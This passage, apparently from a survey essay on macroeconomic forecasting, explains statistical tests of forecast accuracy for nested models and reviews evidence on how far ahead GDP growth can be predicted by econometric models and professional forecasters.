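If the extra predictors are useless, the benchmark's error is unrelated to the gap between the two forecasts, so the term 2e₁(f₂ − f₁) averages about zero. That leaves the squared gap, which is subtracted and never negative, so d is negative on average. Testing whether the mean of d is above zero therefore puts the model with the extra predictors at a disadvantage.

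The denominator is also a problem when the models are nested. Kenneth West showed in 1996 how to adjust the standard error for error in estimating the models' coefficients, but his formula requires d to vary even when both models use their true coefficients. Clark and McCracken (2010) explain in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* that if the larger of two nested models adds only useless predictors, the two models are identical at their true coefficients. The forecasts are then the same, so d is zero in every quarter and its variance is zero.

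Todd Clark and Michael McCracken showed that the usual test statistics don't follow a normal distribution in this case, and derived the distributions they do follow. They published tables of critical values for forecasts one step ahead with errors of constant variance. For other cases they use a bootstrap. The researcher fits the larger model to the data and keeps its residuals, then builds thousands of artificial histories by adding randomly rescaled residuals to the small model's fitted values. This makes the extra predictors useless in the artificial histories. The researcher repeats the whole forecasting exercise on each history, and the real result is significant at the 5 percent level if it exceeds 95 percent of the artificial results.

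Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, proposed something simpler, which is to add the squared gap back:

adjusted difference = MSE₁ − (MSE₂ − average of (f₂ − f₁)²)

The researcher divides the adjusted mean difference by its standard error and compares the result with 1.282 for a 10 percent test or 1.645 for a 5 percent test. In the invented example, the two forecasts differ by one point in four of the eight quarters, so the adjustment is 0.5. This raises the mean difference from 1 to 1.5 and the statistic from 1.13 to 1.44.

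Clark and West tried the test with and without the adjustment on artificial data, in 48 combinations of model and sample size. A 10 percent test should reject a true null hypothesis in 10 percent of samples. The unadjusted test typically did so in 0.8 percent and the adjusted test in 8 percent. Because it rejects too rarely, the unadjusted test also misses real effects. In a simulation based on US GDP growth and an activity index that predicts it, with 80 quarters to estimate the models and 40 forecasts, the unadjusted test detected the index's predictive power in 54 percent of samples and the adjusted test in 96 percent. The adjustment works less well at longer horizons. With 40 forecasts made four quarters ahead and an index that had no predictive power, the adjusted test rejected the true null in 16 percent of samples instead of 10, and a bootstrap corrected most of the excess.

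### Information and accuracy

Clark and West also applied the test to real data, forecasting US GDP growth one quarter ahead for the 80 quarters from 1985 to 2004. They compared an AR(1) with a model that added four lags of the Chicago Fed's national activity index. With a rolling window, the AR(1) had an MSE of 3.89 and the larger model 3.93. The unadjusted statistic was −0.09. The adjustment was 1.09, more than a quarter of the larger model's MSE, and it raised the statistic to 2.07, which is significant at the 5 percent level.

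The index contained information about growth, but with about 67 quarters of data, using it did not make forecasts in those years more accurate than the autoregression's. A larger sample might have let the model use that information.

Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, argue that tests of forecast accuracy should include the effect of estimation error. They compare forecasting methods, each consisting of a model, an estimation technique and a data window length. Their null hypothesis is that two methods have the same expected loss, given current information and using the coefficients as actually estimated. A small, wrong model can therefore forecast better than a large, correct one if the large model's coefficients are imprecise. In its simplest form, the test uses the same calculation as Diebold and Mariano's. Normal critical values are valid even for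 nested models because the data window has a fixed length, so estimation error does not vanish as the sample grows.

That requirement is also the method's main limit. With an expanding window, the estimates gradually approach the true coefficients, and the theory no longer applies. *Nested forecast model comparisons* (Clark and McCracken, 2009) gets around this by treating the extra coefficients as nonzero but so small that leaving them out reduces accuracy as much as estimating them does. This is the same break-even point as in the condition R² > (k−1)/(T+k) for a regression against the average.

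The sceptical claim about GDP forecasts is about their accuracy. A paper may report an MSE ratio of 1.01 with asterisks from a Clark–West test. The asterisks mean that the model would probably beat the benchmark if its coefficients were known, not that it did beat it.

Almost all of this theory also assumes that the data are never revised. Clark and McCracken report that if revisions partly correct noise in the early figures, the standard statistics for nested models increase without limit as the sample grows, even when the null hypothesis is true. They devised a variant that avoids this, but in 2010 they knew of no other work on the problem.

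### Regressing growth on the forecast

Another way to look for information in a forecast is to regress outcomes on it, as Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz did in 1969:

growth = a + b × forecast + error

If forecasters use their information efficiently, a is 0 and b is 1. If the forecast contains no information, b is 0. A slope b between 0 and 1 means that the forecasts are positively related to growth but vary too much. In the earlier example of forecasts with half the standard deviation of growth and a correlation of 0.2 with it, the slope is 0.4, which is why cutting their departures from the average by 60 percent helped. In the eight-quarter example the slope is 1.29, so those forecasts, if anything, varied too little.

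Forecast encompassing extends the idea to two forecasts. Suppose a researcher combines them with weight w:

combined forecast = (1 − w) × f₁ + w × f₂

If the most accurate combination has w = 0, f₂ adds nothing to f₁, and f₁ "encompasses" f₂. Harvey and colleagues test for this by applying the Diebold–Mariano procedure to e₁(e₁ − e₂) instead of the loss difference. The Clark–West statistic has exactly twice this quantity in its numerator, so it is also an encompassing test. When f₁ is average growth, testing w = 0 amounts to testing b = 0 in the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression.

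### Tests for the last informative horizon

Breitung and Knüppel use these tools to find how many quarters ahead a forecast remains informative, meaning that its expected squared error is smaller than the variance of growth. They propose one test based on squared errors and another based on the regression. Both require only the forecasts and the outcomes, so they can be used on surveys whose forecasting methods are not public.

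The squared-error test compares the forecast's MSE with the variance of growth in the evaluation period. Under the null hypothesis, the forecaster always predicts the true long-run average. No constant forecast can have a lower MSE than the evaluation period's own average, so this forecaster's MSE is at least as large as the variance. In large samples, the MSE minus the variance follows a known distribution (chi-squared with one degree of freedom, after scaling). An unusually small or negative gap is a sign that the forecast contains information. The 5 percent critical value is only 0.0039, so in practice the forecast passes whenever its MSE is below the variance. In the invented example, growth averaged 3.75 percent, the squared deviations from that average add up to 13.5, and the forecaster's squared errors add up to 10. The forecast therefore passes, although the ordinary Diebold–Mariano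 test against 3 percent was far from significant.

Because this threshold is so lenient, uninformative forecasts passed in about 11 percent of Breitung and Knüppel's simulated samples instead of the intended 5 percent, with 200 quarters to estimate a model and 50 forecasts. They passed the regression test, which checks whether b is greater than 0, in only about 2 percent. But the regression corrects for bias and excess movement, so a forecast with these faults can pass the test and still be less accurate than the average. In the 2021 journal version, Breitung and Knüppel added tests against the average that a forecaster could have calculated at the time.

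To find the last informative horizon, researchers test each horizon in turn, starting with the shortest, until the test fails to reject the hypothesis that the forecast is uninformative. They then take the horizon just before that one. This rule relies on the fact that the expected error of an efficient forecast cannot fall as the horizon grows, so a forecast that is uninformative two quarters ahead should also be uninformative three quarters ahead. For professional forecasts of GDP growth, the last informative horizon found this way is typically one or two quarters after the current quarter.

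### How often the tests miss a real signal

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect that exists. Breitung and Knüppel measured power on artificial series in which 7 percent of the variance was predictable one step ahead and none further ahead. They estimated an autoregression on an initial 100 observations and updated it as the sample grew. The table shows how often each test, at the 5 percent level, indicated that the forecasts were informative.

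| Test | One step, 50 forecasts | One step, 100 forecasts | Two steps, 50 forecasts | Two steps, 100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Diebold–Mariano | 12% | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| Squared-error test | 71% | 83% | 13% | 9% |
| Regression test | 61% | 81% | 4% | 3% |

A perfect test would detect the signal in every sample at one step, while any detection at two steps is a false alarm. With normal critical values, the classical test missed the signal in seven out of eight samples of 50 forecasts, or more than twelve years of quarterly data, and in four out of five samples of 100. A researcher who relied on it would have concluded, in most samples, that these forecasts were worthless at every horizon. The squared-error test has the highest detection rate partly because it also gives the most false alarms.

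In their simulation of US growth, with φ = 0.42, predictability instead fades gradually and never reaches zero. With 100 forecasts, the regression test detected it in 99 percent of samples at one step, 33 percent at two, 6 percent at three and 4 percent at four. The sequential rule most often stopped at one step, and it found all four horizons informative in only about 1 percent of samples. This result greatly understates how far ahead growth is predictable in principle, but it is about right for what a forecaster can use, because the estimated autoregression was already less accurate than the evaluation-period average at two steps.

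Breitung and Knüppel also give a formula that helps in planning a test. For a 5 percent regression test, power depends on

λ = √(n × R² / (1 − R²))

where R² is the predictable share, and power is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 − λ. The formula ignores estimation error and overlapping forecasts, so it is only a rough guide. With φ = 0.35 and 80 forecasts, or twenty years of data, it gives the following.

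| s | h | Predictable share | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12% | 95% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5% | 29% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2% | 10% |

Even a perfectly efficient forecast would therefore look informative for the current quarter but usually not for the next. A researcher would need about 400 quarters of forecasts, or 100 years, to detect a predictable share of 1.5 percent four times out of five.

Failing to reject the null hypothesis is thus weak evidence that two forecasts are equally accurate. A confidence interval is more useful than the test result because it shows how large the difference could be. In Clark and West's GDP comparison, the autoregression's MSE was lower by 0.04, with a standard error of 0.49. A rough 95 percent interval runs from the larger model being 26 percent worse to its being 24 percent better, so 80 quarters of data were too few to show whether the larger model improved or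 worsened the forecasts. Better evidence of equal accuracy would be a narrow interval around an MSE ratio of 1, or ratios close to 1 in many countries and periods.

### Trying models until one wins

Besides overlooking real predictability because their tests have low power, researchers find predictability that isn't there when they search through many models. If twenty useless models are each tested independently at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Trying several horizons, lag lengths and countries multiplies the number of tests. Economists call this kind of search data snooping or data mining.

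A test of the best model has to account for how many models were tried. For a single model, the statistic must exceed 1.645. The threshold rises to 2.12 for the best of three independent models and 2.80 for the best of twenty. Clark and West's statistic of 2.07 for the activity index is therefore significant if the index was the only candidate, but not if it was the best of three independent models. Real models use much of the same data and their errors are correlated, so the true thresholds are lower than these, and researchers have to simulate them.

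Clark and McCracken's survey describes several procedures for comparing many forecasts with one benchmark. In 2000, Halbert White proposed a bootstrap test of whether the best forecast is significantly more accurate than the benchmark. Peter Hansen modified it in 2005 so that adding a few very bad models would affect the result less. Both tests apply to models that do not nest the benchmark, meaning they do not contain it as a special case, but many GDP models do. For a small group of models that nest the benchmark, Kirstin Hubrich and Kenneth West calculate an adjusted statistic for each model and compare the largest with simulated maximums.

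Out-of-sample testing does not eliminate data mining, although many economists have adopted it partly for that purpose. A researcher in 2026 who tests a model on 1985 to 2019 knows how those years turned out, and can drop the specifications that missed the 2008 recession before publishing the rest. Diebold points out that out-of-sample tests even give researchers something more to search over, the date at which the evaluation starts. He prefers to compare models on the whole sample, with a penalty for each extra coefficient, because discarding data lowers power. Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian likewise argued in 2004 that out-of-sample tests are no more robust to data mining than full-sample tests with appropriate critical values, and have less power.

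According to Clark and McCracken, the best reason to keep out-of-sample tests is that they can reveal when a relationship has stopped holding. If a relationship holds for twenty years and then disappears, a single regression over the whole period may still show it as significant, but a sequence of forecasts based on it will start to miss. Forecasts published before the outcome have a further advantage, because nobody can change the model afterward. Even then, if we pick the most accurate forecaster from a panel of forty, part of that forecaster's record is luck.

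## Contests between econometric models on past data

Economists have proposed many predictors of GDP growth, usually because they fitted past data well. Out-of-sample tests measure how much they would have helped a forecaster. At a horizon of a year, most predictors give less accurate forecasts than a simple benchmark, and many that are more accurate in one period are no longer so in the next.

### Interest rates, share prices and other single predictors

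Asset prices look promising as predictors of growth because they depend on what investors expect and are not revised later. The best known of these predictors is the term spread, the interest rate on long-term government bonds minus a short-term rate, which has often turned negative before American recessions.

Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, collected up to 43 series for each of seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) from 1959 to 1999. They forecast total GDP growth over the four quarters after the last one in the data (h = 0 to h = 3). None of these quarters had been published, so carry-over does not inflate the forecasts' measured accuracy. Each model added one predictor to an autoregression, and the benchmark was an autoregression alone. They used revised data throughout, and the forecasts covered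 two periods, 1971–84 and 1985–99.

The term spread's MSE ratio rose from 0.48 in the first period to 2.51 in the second in the United States, and from 0.51 to 1.09 in Germany. The American reversal came almost entirely from smaller errors in the benchmark autoregression, whose RMSE fell from 3.19 points to 1.31 as growth became steadier. The ratios imply that the spread model's RMSE only fell from about 2.2 to 2.1.

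Other predictors were just as erratic. The table covers forecasts made four quarters ahead for 211 combinations of an asset price, a country and a measure of output (GDP or industrial production).

| | Beat the autoregression in 1985–99 | Lost in 1985–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the autoregression in 1971–84 | 10% | 21% |
| Lost in 1971–84 | 16% | 53% |

If success in the two periods were unrelated, 8 percent would have won in both. About a third of the early winners won again, compared with just under a quarter of the early losers. The size of the gains was even less dependable, since the correlation between the log ratios in the two periods was −0.21.

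Some of this could be chance, because MSE ratios from fifteen years of data are imprecise. Stock and Watson checked by simulating data in which each predictor's relationship with output or inflation never changed. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles, the difference between a model's two ratios had a range of 0.27 in the simulations and 1.00 in the real data, so most of the instability was genuine.

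The predictor was statistically significant over the full sample in 44 percent of the output equations, but only 12 percent of predictors beat the autoregression in both periods at a horizon of two quarters. Significant predictors were no more likely than the others to beat it in both periods.

Stock and Watson argue that some variables do predict growth, but only in some periods, and that conventional models handle this instability badly. They found that taking the median of many single-predictor forecasts avoided the worst failures. But a predictor that works only some of the time is of little use to a forecaster who cannot tell whether it will work next year.

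The same exercise compared the two main benchmarks. In ten of thirteen country-period combinations, the constant-growth rule's MSE was between 3 percent lower and 13 percent higher than the autoregression's. In the other three it was 37, 51 and 188 percent higher. The two rules are therefore usually about equally accurate a year ahead. The exceptions probably come from countries where growth slowed permanently, because an average over the whole past adjusts slowly to such a change.

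### Components of spending

GDP growth is volatile partly because of swings in firms' inventories, imports and exports. Removing these items might show more clearly where the economy is heading, much as economists remove food and energy prices to study inflation. *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates*, a working paper by Christian Garciga and Edward Knotek of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, tests this idea using the US data available at the time of each forecast.

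The paper tested six series as predictors of GDP growth. The three that proved useful were consumer spending, domestic final purchases (GDP without inventories and net exports), and domestic final purchases without government spending. The others were GDP without inventories, gross domestic income (which measures the same output as GDP by adding up incomes), and the average of GDP and gross domestic income. Each series went into 13 forecasting equations, making 78 models. The simplest equation used the series' latest growth rate as the forecast of GDP growth, and the rest were regressions with one to four lags. The benchmark was an AR(2), which an earlier survey by Chauvet and Potter had found hard to beat. The test covered 100 quarters from 1992 to 2016 and compared the forecasts with BEA's third estimate of GDP growth for each quarter.

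The paper reports gains "over horizons of 1 to 3 quarters", counting from the last published quarter. The corresponding values of h depend on the date of the forecast. In one exercise the forecasts date from the middle of the quarter, when BEA has just published the previous quarter's growth. In the other they date from the start of the quarter, before that figure is published, so the first step is a forecast of the previous quarter. The table shows the best of the 78 models in each case, with the paper's RMSE ratios squared to give MSE ratios.

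| Quarter being forecast | Made in mid-quarter | Made at the start of the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Previous (h = −1) | already published | 0.83 |
| Current (h = 0) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Next (h = 1) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Two ahead (h = 2) | 0.96 | no meaningful gain |
| Three ahead (h = 3) | no meaningful gain | no meaningful gain |

These are the best results out of 78, picked afterwards, so they overstate what a forecaster could have expected. Across all the models and the three horizons of the mid-quarter exercise, only six of 234 comparisons showed an improvement that was significant at the 10 percent level. If every model had been as accurate as the benchmark, chance alone would have produced about twelve. However, such tests often miss small gains, and nearly every regression that used one of the three useful series beat the AR(2) for the current quarter. Much of the advantage came from eleven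 recession quarters.

The AR(2)'s errors also fit the theory. Its mid-quarter forecasts had an RMSE of 2.16 points for the current quarter, 2.26 for the next and 2.29 for the one after (h = 2). Its MSE was therefore 11 percent lower for the current quarter than at h = 2, close to the predictable share of 12 percent in the earlier calculation with φ = 0.35. That calculation also gave a predictable share of almost nothing beyond the next quarter.

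The accuracy of models that used gross domestic income (GDI) depended on when in the quarter the forecast was made. BEA publishes GDI later than GDP, so in mid-quarter the latest GDI figure is usually a quarter older than the latest GDP figure. GDI models run at that point were less accurate than the AR(2) almost everywhere. At the start of the quarter, the latest figures for both series cover the same quarter, and the better GDI models had a mean squared error 8 to 10 percent below the AR(2)'s for the quarter just ended.

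In 2015 the Council of Economic Advisers found, using revised data, that domestic purchases without government spending had the closest correlation with GDP growth one quarter later. That close fit did not carry over to Garciga and Knotek's real-time test, where the series forecast GDP growth no better than consumer spending alone.

### Oil prices, on revised and real-time data

A test on revised data gives the forecaster figures that did not exist at the time. Ravazzolo and Rothman (2012), in *Oil and US GDP*, ran the same contest on revised data and on the data available at the time to see how much this matters. Their benchmark was an AR(4) for US growth, estimated on data starting in 1975, and the competing models added four lags of an oil price measure. The table gives MSE ratios for the model using the growth rate of the dollar price of oil at h = 3, which they call four steps ahead.

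| Test period | Revised data | Real-time data |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2009 | 0.967 | 1.069 |
| 1995–2009 | 0.923 | 0.959 |
| 2000–2009 | 0.909 | 0.931 |

Over the full period, oil reduced the error by 3 percent on revised data and increased it by 7 percent in real time. Yet the Clark–West test was highly significant in both cases, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.004. In the real-time result, as in earlier examples, the predictor contains information about growth but makes the forecasts worse because the forecaster must estimate four more coefficients. Ravazzolo and Rothman mention a real-time improvement of 1 percent in their conclusion, but in their tables every oil model had a ratio above 1 at this horizon over the full period.

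The real-time figures also depend on the starting date. Dropping the first five years, which include the jump in oil prices after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, turns the oil model's loss into a gain. Its MSE in those years must therefore have been about 40 to 50 percent above the benchmark's.

The two columns differ in the growth rate being forecast as well as in the forecaster's information. The real-time forecasts predict the first published rate, and the others predict the latest revised one. The benchmark's MSE was 0.33 in real time and 0.47 on revised data.

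The choice between revised and real-time data can reverse the trend in a predictor's performance. A popular measure in this literature counts only oil price increases that take the price above its peak of the previous four quarters. Ravazzolo and Rothman tracked its performance over moving windows of about ten years. Its predictive content rose almost steadily on revised data and was significant in the later windows, but on real-time data it fell almost steadily and was significant only in the early ones. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) cites a similar finding by Ellingsen, Larsen and Thorsrud that the choice of data vintage can change which predictors look informative for GDP nowcasts.

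The price of oil may also have stood in for global economic activity. When the benchmark included an index of that activity based on shipping rates, the dollar price of oil no longer had significant predictive content in real time. Adding the index to the AR(4) lowered its real-time MSE by about 7 percent at h = 3. But the index was one of eight candidates that Ravazzolo and Rothman tried, including interest rates, the term spread and a combination of the others, and six of the eight did not improve on the AR(4).

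### Larger, non-linear and structural models

If single predictors are unreliable, a model that combines many might do better. A vector autoregression, or VAR, forecasts several series together, using the past values of all of them to predict each one. With hundreds of series, a VAR has far too many coefficients to estimate reliably, so economists shrink them toward preset values (a Bayesian VAR) or set most of them to zero (the LASSO). A factor model instead condenses the series into a few common components and forecasts from those.

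Moramarco (2021), in *Financial-Cycle Ratios and Medium-Term Predictions of GDP*, compared these methods on up to 262 US series. The target was cumulative growth over the next one, three and five years, for periods ending between 1990 and 2017, and the benchmark was an autoregression. The data were revised. The MSE ratios were:

| Growth over | Large Bayesian VAR | LASSO VAR | Factor model | Average of single-predictor forecasts |
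|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 3 years | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 5 years | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

These figures are somewhat too favourable to the first three methods because, for each horizon, Moramarco reports results for the amount of shrinkage, or the number of factors, that gave the best forecasts in the test. No forecaster could have known these settings in advance. The plain average of forecasts did not require such a choice, and its advantage had disappeared by the third year.

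Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2017), in *Forecasting economic activity in data-rich environment*, reached a more favourable verdict. They compared five classes of models with an autoregression and found that models using many series, and averages of forecasts, predicted real activity best. But they measured activity by industrial production and employment, and models that forecast those two series well may not forecast GDP well, because GDP also includes services, trade and inventories. Like Stock and Watson, they found that the best specification changed a great deal over time.

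The relationship between growth and its predictors might also be non-linear, differing between booms and recessions, for example, or drifting over the years. In *A Linear Benchmark for Forecasting GDP Growth and Inflation?* (2008), Massimiliano Marcellino tested many kinds of these models on US data and concluded that carefully specified linear models were generally hard to beat, with some exceptions. Later evidence is similar. In Moramarco's test, a large VAR with drifting coefficients had MSE ratios of 0.91, 0.98 and 1.14 at one, three and five years, no better than the large models with fixed coefficients. According to Ravazzolo and Rothman, Alquist, Kilian and Vigfusson cut the MSE of an AR(4) by up to 12 percent with non-linear oil models on revised data. They distrusted the result because the models often predicted recessions that never came and implied that the financial crisis played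 no part in the slump of 2008.

Structural models start from economic theory. Their equations describe how households, firms and the central bank behave, and economists call the modern kind dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. Whether they forecast well depends heavily on the comparison:

- Rochelle Edge, Michael Kiley and Jean-Philippe Laforte (2010) compared a Federal Reserve Board model with the Fed staff's own forecasts and with simple time-series models. Their benchmark for GDP growth was an AR(2), according to *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates*. They concluded that such models deserve a place among a central bank's forecasting tools.
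- Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide (2013) compared a structural model with the Fed staff's forecasts and with Blue Chip, a monthly survey of private forecasters.
- Edge and Refet Gürkaynak (2010) also judged the forecasts on an absolute basis, by how well they predicted growth at all. During the Great Moderation, the calmer period that began in the mid-1980s, their structural model forecast growth very poorly. Statistical models and expert judgement did equally poorly.

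The last result changes how to interpret the other two, because matching the professionals' accuracy is little evidence of a structural model's skill if the professionals do no better than the average at that horizon.

Recent comparisons mostly test machine learning models, but against the same benchmarks as before. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) includes a test of GDP nowcasts that the Reserve Bank of New Zealand made for 2009 to early 2019 using gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees. Their accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.24) from that of an ARIMA model, a close relative of the autoregression, though 41 quarters are too few to rule out a real difference. *MACROCAST* (2026) uses an AR(1) as its benchmark on US real-time data from 1999 to 2024, and leaves out forecasts for the first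 half of 2020 so the pandemic does not distort the comparison.

### Financial ratios and growth over three to five years

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from two predictors in Moramarco's study: the ratio of house prices to the average rent of the past ten years, and the debt of unincorporated businesses, most of them small, relative to business income. High values of either ratio tend to precede several years of slow growth. The table gives MSE ratios against the autoregression for models with only one of these predictors. The predictor enters either a separate regression for each horizon (direct) or a VAR.

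| Predictor and method | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices to rents, direct | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| House prices to rents, VAR | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Small-business debt, direct | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Small-business debt, VAR | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

These gains are larger than those of the bigger models in the same test at every horizon, and all of them are larger at three and five years than at one. A plausible explanation is that households and small firms borrow against property, so when prices and debts are high, a fall in house prices reduces their ability to borrow and spend for years.

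The result does not depend on the financial crisis alone. For periods ending before mid-2007, small-business debt was already the best predictor at every horizon, so a forecaster could have picked it in advance. The ratio of house prices to rents stood out only at five years. After the crisis, both remained among the best predictors at three and five years. Moramarco also repeated the test with the available data vintages, and the two ratios still performed best, although real-time figures for small-business debt begin only in 2010.

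The test provides little independent data on five-year forecasts. It has 112 of them, one per quarter, but each shares 19 of its 20 quarters with the next. The first covers growth from early 1985 to early 1990, and the last ends in late 2017. That span holds only six non-overlapping five-year periods, and the corresponding span for three-year forecasts holds ten. Overlapping forecasts add a little information. If the shocks to growth are independent and normally distributed, two five-year errors made j quarters apart have a correlation of 1 − j/20, and their squares have a correlation of (1 − j/20)². With these correlations, the average of the 112 squared errors is about as precise as an average of eight independent ones. For three-year forecasts the number is fourteen.

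Moramarco's test of whether the advantage lasted through changing conditions makes too little allowance for this. The test compares the best single-predictor models with the larger models. Moramarco allows for correlation over only two quarters because autoregressions of the differences in squared error generally needed no more than two lags. But correlation can last much longer than the number of lags. A series with a single lag and a coefficient of 0.9 still has a correlation of 0.35 with its own value ten quarters earlier. If the differences follow the overlap pattern above, the five-year statistics are about 2.2 times too large. Dividing them by 2.2 puts three of the four comparisons with statistical models below the 5 percent critical value and the fourth almost exactly on it. Even before this correction, the ordinary Diebold–Mariano tests gave weaker evidence, with p-values between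 0.04 and 0.11 for the same comparisons.

The two ratios were also the best performers among the 262 variables searched. In the direct regressions, only four variables beat the autoregression at three years and only five at five years, and two of those were versions of the same house price ratio. With so few independent periods, a slow-moving variable can match the ups and downs of growth by coincidence. But the two ratios did much better than nearly all the other variables, and a lucky variable would not usually keep its rank both before and after the crisis.

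The gain may also partly reflect a weak benchmark. The autoregression's RMSE was 1.74 percent for one-year growth and 5.61 percent for five-year growth, or 3.2 times as large. If its errors in successive years had been unrelated, the five-year figure would have been only √5, or about 2.2, times as large. The benchmark therefore tended to miss in the same direction for years at a time. A shift in average growth could explain this, because an autoregression's forecast five years ahead is little more than the average of its estimation sample, which here went back to the late 1960s. American growth was slower after 2000. A ratio that drifted upward over the same decades would then appear to predict a slowdown that a more recent average would also have captured. Moramarco keeps the full-sample autoregression as the benchmark even when re-estimating the other models on rolling windows, so the results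 do not show how much of the gain would remain against a benchmark such as the average of the past fifteen years.

Forecasts of growth in a single later year test the sceptics' claim more directly, and the gains are smaller. The VAR with house prices to rents had an MSE ratio of 0.68 for growth during the third year ahead and 0.71 for the fifth. The VAR with small-business debt had a ratio of 0.88 for the third year and was not among the four best for the fifth. In the direct regressions, neither predictor was among the five best at these horizons. The best was a corporate bond yield, with MSE ratios of 0.93 and 0.90.

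Even if the five-year results are genuine, growth may still be only very weakly predictable from quarter to quarter. Suppose that 5 percent of the variance of quarterly growth comes from a slow component that stays the same for five years, and the rest is noise. A forecaster who knows the slow component removes only 5 percent of the squared error for any single quarter. Over 20 quarters, the slow component adds up while the noise largely cancels. If the variance of quarterly growth is 1, the variance of the slow part grows by a factor of 400, from 0.05 to 20, and that of the noise by a factor of 20, from 0.95 to 19. The slow component therefore explains 20 / (20 + 19), or just over half, of the variance of five-year growth.

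Testing such a claim properly takes far more history. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used annual data on GDP per head for 17 countries, starting in 1871, to study average growth over 10, 25 and 50 years. Even then, each country had only about ten separate decades to forecast. They tested whether the models' ranges of uncertainty were reliable. For series like GDP growth, a simple AR(1) did reasonably well at 10 and 25 years, but no model did at 50. New evidence on the two financial ratios will come slowly. Only one more separate five-year period has finished since Moramarco's sample ended in 2017, and it includes the pandemic.

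## The record of professional and official forecasters

Forecasters at banks, research institutes and central banks have information that econometric models lack, such as news of a strike that has just begun or a tax rise due next spring. If this information makes growth predictable several quarters ahead, their record should show it.

### Quarterly growth in the G7

Breitung and Knüppel applied their two tests to quarterly forecasts from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys private forecasters. For each of the G7 countries and the euro area, they used the average forecast for the current quarter and the next six. The full sample covers 79 quarters, from the third quarter of 1996 to the first quarter of 2016, and the benchmark is average growth over the same quarters. The table gives the last informative horizon, counting the current quarter as 0.

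| | Squared-error test | Regression test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 2 |
| Euro area | 2 | 2 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Germany | 1 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| Italy | 1 | 5 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 4 |
| Median | 1.5 | 2 |

The panels usually reply in the first half of a quarter's last month. An American forecast from early March therefore held some information about growth from July to September, but the tests detected none about growth from October to December.

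The two tests' results differ most for Italy and France. Breitung and Knüppel suggest that bias may explain such differences, since only the squared-error test penalises it. If they are right, an Italian firm predicting growth two quarters ahead would have done at least as well with the average as with the uncorrected forecasts. To use the information in the forecasts, it would have had to know the size of the bias in advance.

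With only 79 quarters of data, a forecast that predicts roughly 7 percent of the variance of growth passes the regression test four times out of five, and one that predicts 3 percent passes only about half the time. The panels may therefore have known a little about growth three or four quarters ahead. But predicting even 7 percent of the variance lowers the root mean squared error by less than 4 percent.

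The panels could forecast consumer spending more than a year ahead when the cause of a change was already public. Japan and Britain made several large changes to value-added tax, which governments usually announce well in advance. Households buy before a rise and cut back after it, so forecasters can anticipate the swing. With the quarters affected by these changes included, the consumption forecasts for both countries were informative on both tests for at least six quarters. Without them, the squared-error test did not show even the current-quarter estimate to be informative for either country.

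### Annual growth

Studies of annual growth rates report much longer horizons. According to Breitung and Knüppel, Galbraith and Tkacz found forecasts of quarterly growth barely informative beyond one quarter, but forecasts of year-on-year growth informative for about four. These horizons are counted from the last quarter in the data, so for a forecast made in mid-quarter they correspond to h = 0 and h = 3. Isiklar and Lahiri (2006), in *How far ahead can we forecast?*, found private forecasts of calendar-year growth useful up to about 18 months before the end of the year. These results are consistent with the short horizon for quarterly growth because annual rates include growth in quarters close to the forecast date. Year-on-year growth at h = 3 includes the current quarter, and 18 months before a year ends, forecasters are already in the third quarter of the previous year, whose growth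 counts toward the calendar-year rate.

Galbraith and Tkacz also compared the limits they found with the horizons in a large sample of published forecasting studies. Many studies reported forecasts beyond the point where the models stopped improving on the average, often far beyond it.

Isiklar and Lahiri used monthly Consensus Economics surveys for 18 rich countries from October 1989 to June 2004. Panelists first forecast a year's growth in January of the previous year, 24 months before the year ends, and make their last forecast in December of the year itself. In most countries the first forecasts lay in a narrow band, often between 2 and 3 percent, and barely moved for the next six months, so at that range the panelists were more or less forecasting average growth.

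In the median country, the mean squared error fell by 53 percent from forecasts made 24 months before the end of the year to those made 12 months before. Under the earlier assumptions about persistence, carry-over from the previous year would account for 32 to 47 percent. The panels probably also knew something about the first quarter or two of the new year, especially since the fourth-quarter figure is not yet out in January.

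The timing of the improvement also suggests that forecasters could not see far ahead. Forecasts usually improved most from December to March, between 13 and 10 months before the end of the year being forecast. First-quarter growth has the largest weight in calendar-year growth, so forecasters learned most about the year while that quarter was under way or about to begin. If they could predict growth well two quarters ahead, most of that improvement would have come the previous summer.

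Forecasters also reacted too little to what they learned. Suppose news justifies a revision of 1 point and the forecaster revises by a fraction r. The expected squared error then falls by

1 − (1 − r)²

If a forecast is off by 1 percentage point, a full revision reduces the squared error by 1, which equals the square of the revision. A half-point revision reduces it by 0.75, although the squared revision is only 0.25. A fall in the mean squared error that exceeds the mean squared revision therefore points to underreaction. Isiklar and Lahiri found this pattern at all horizons in most of the countries. A reader could have improved the forecasts by exaggerating each revision, but only after news had prompted forecasters to revise.

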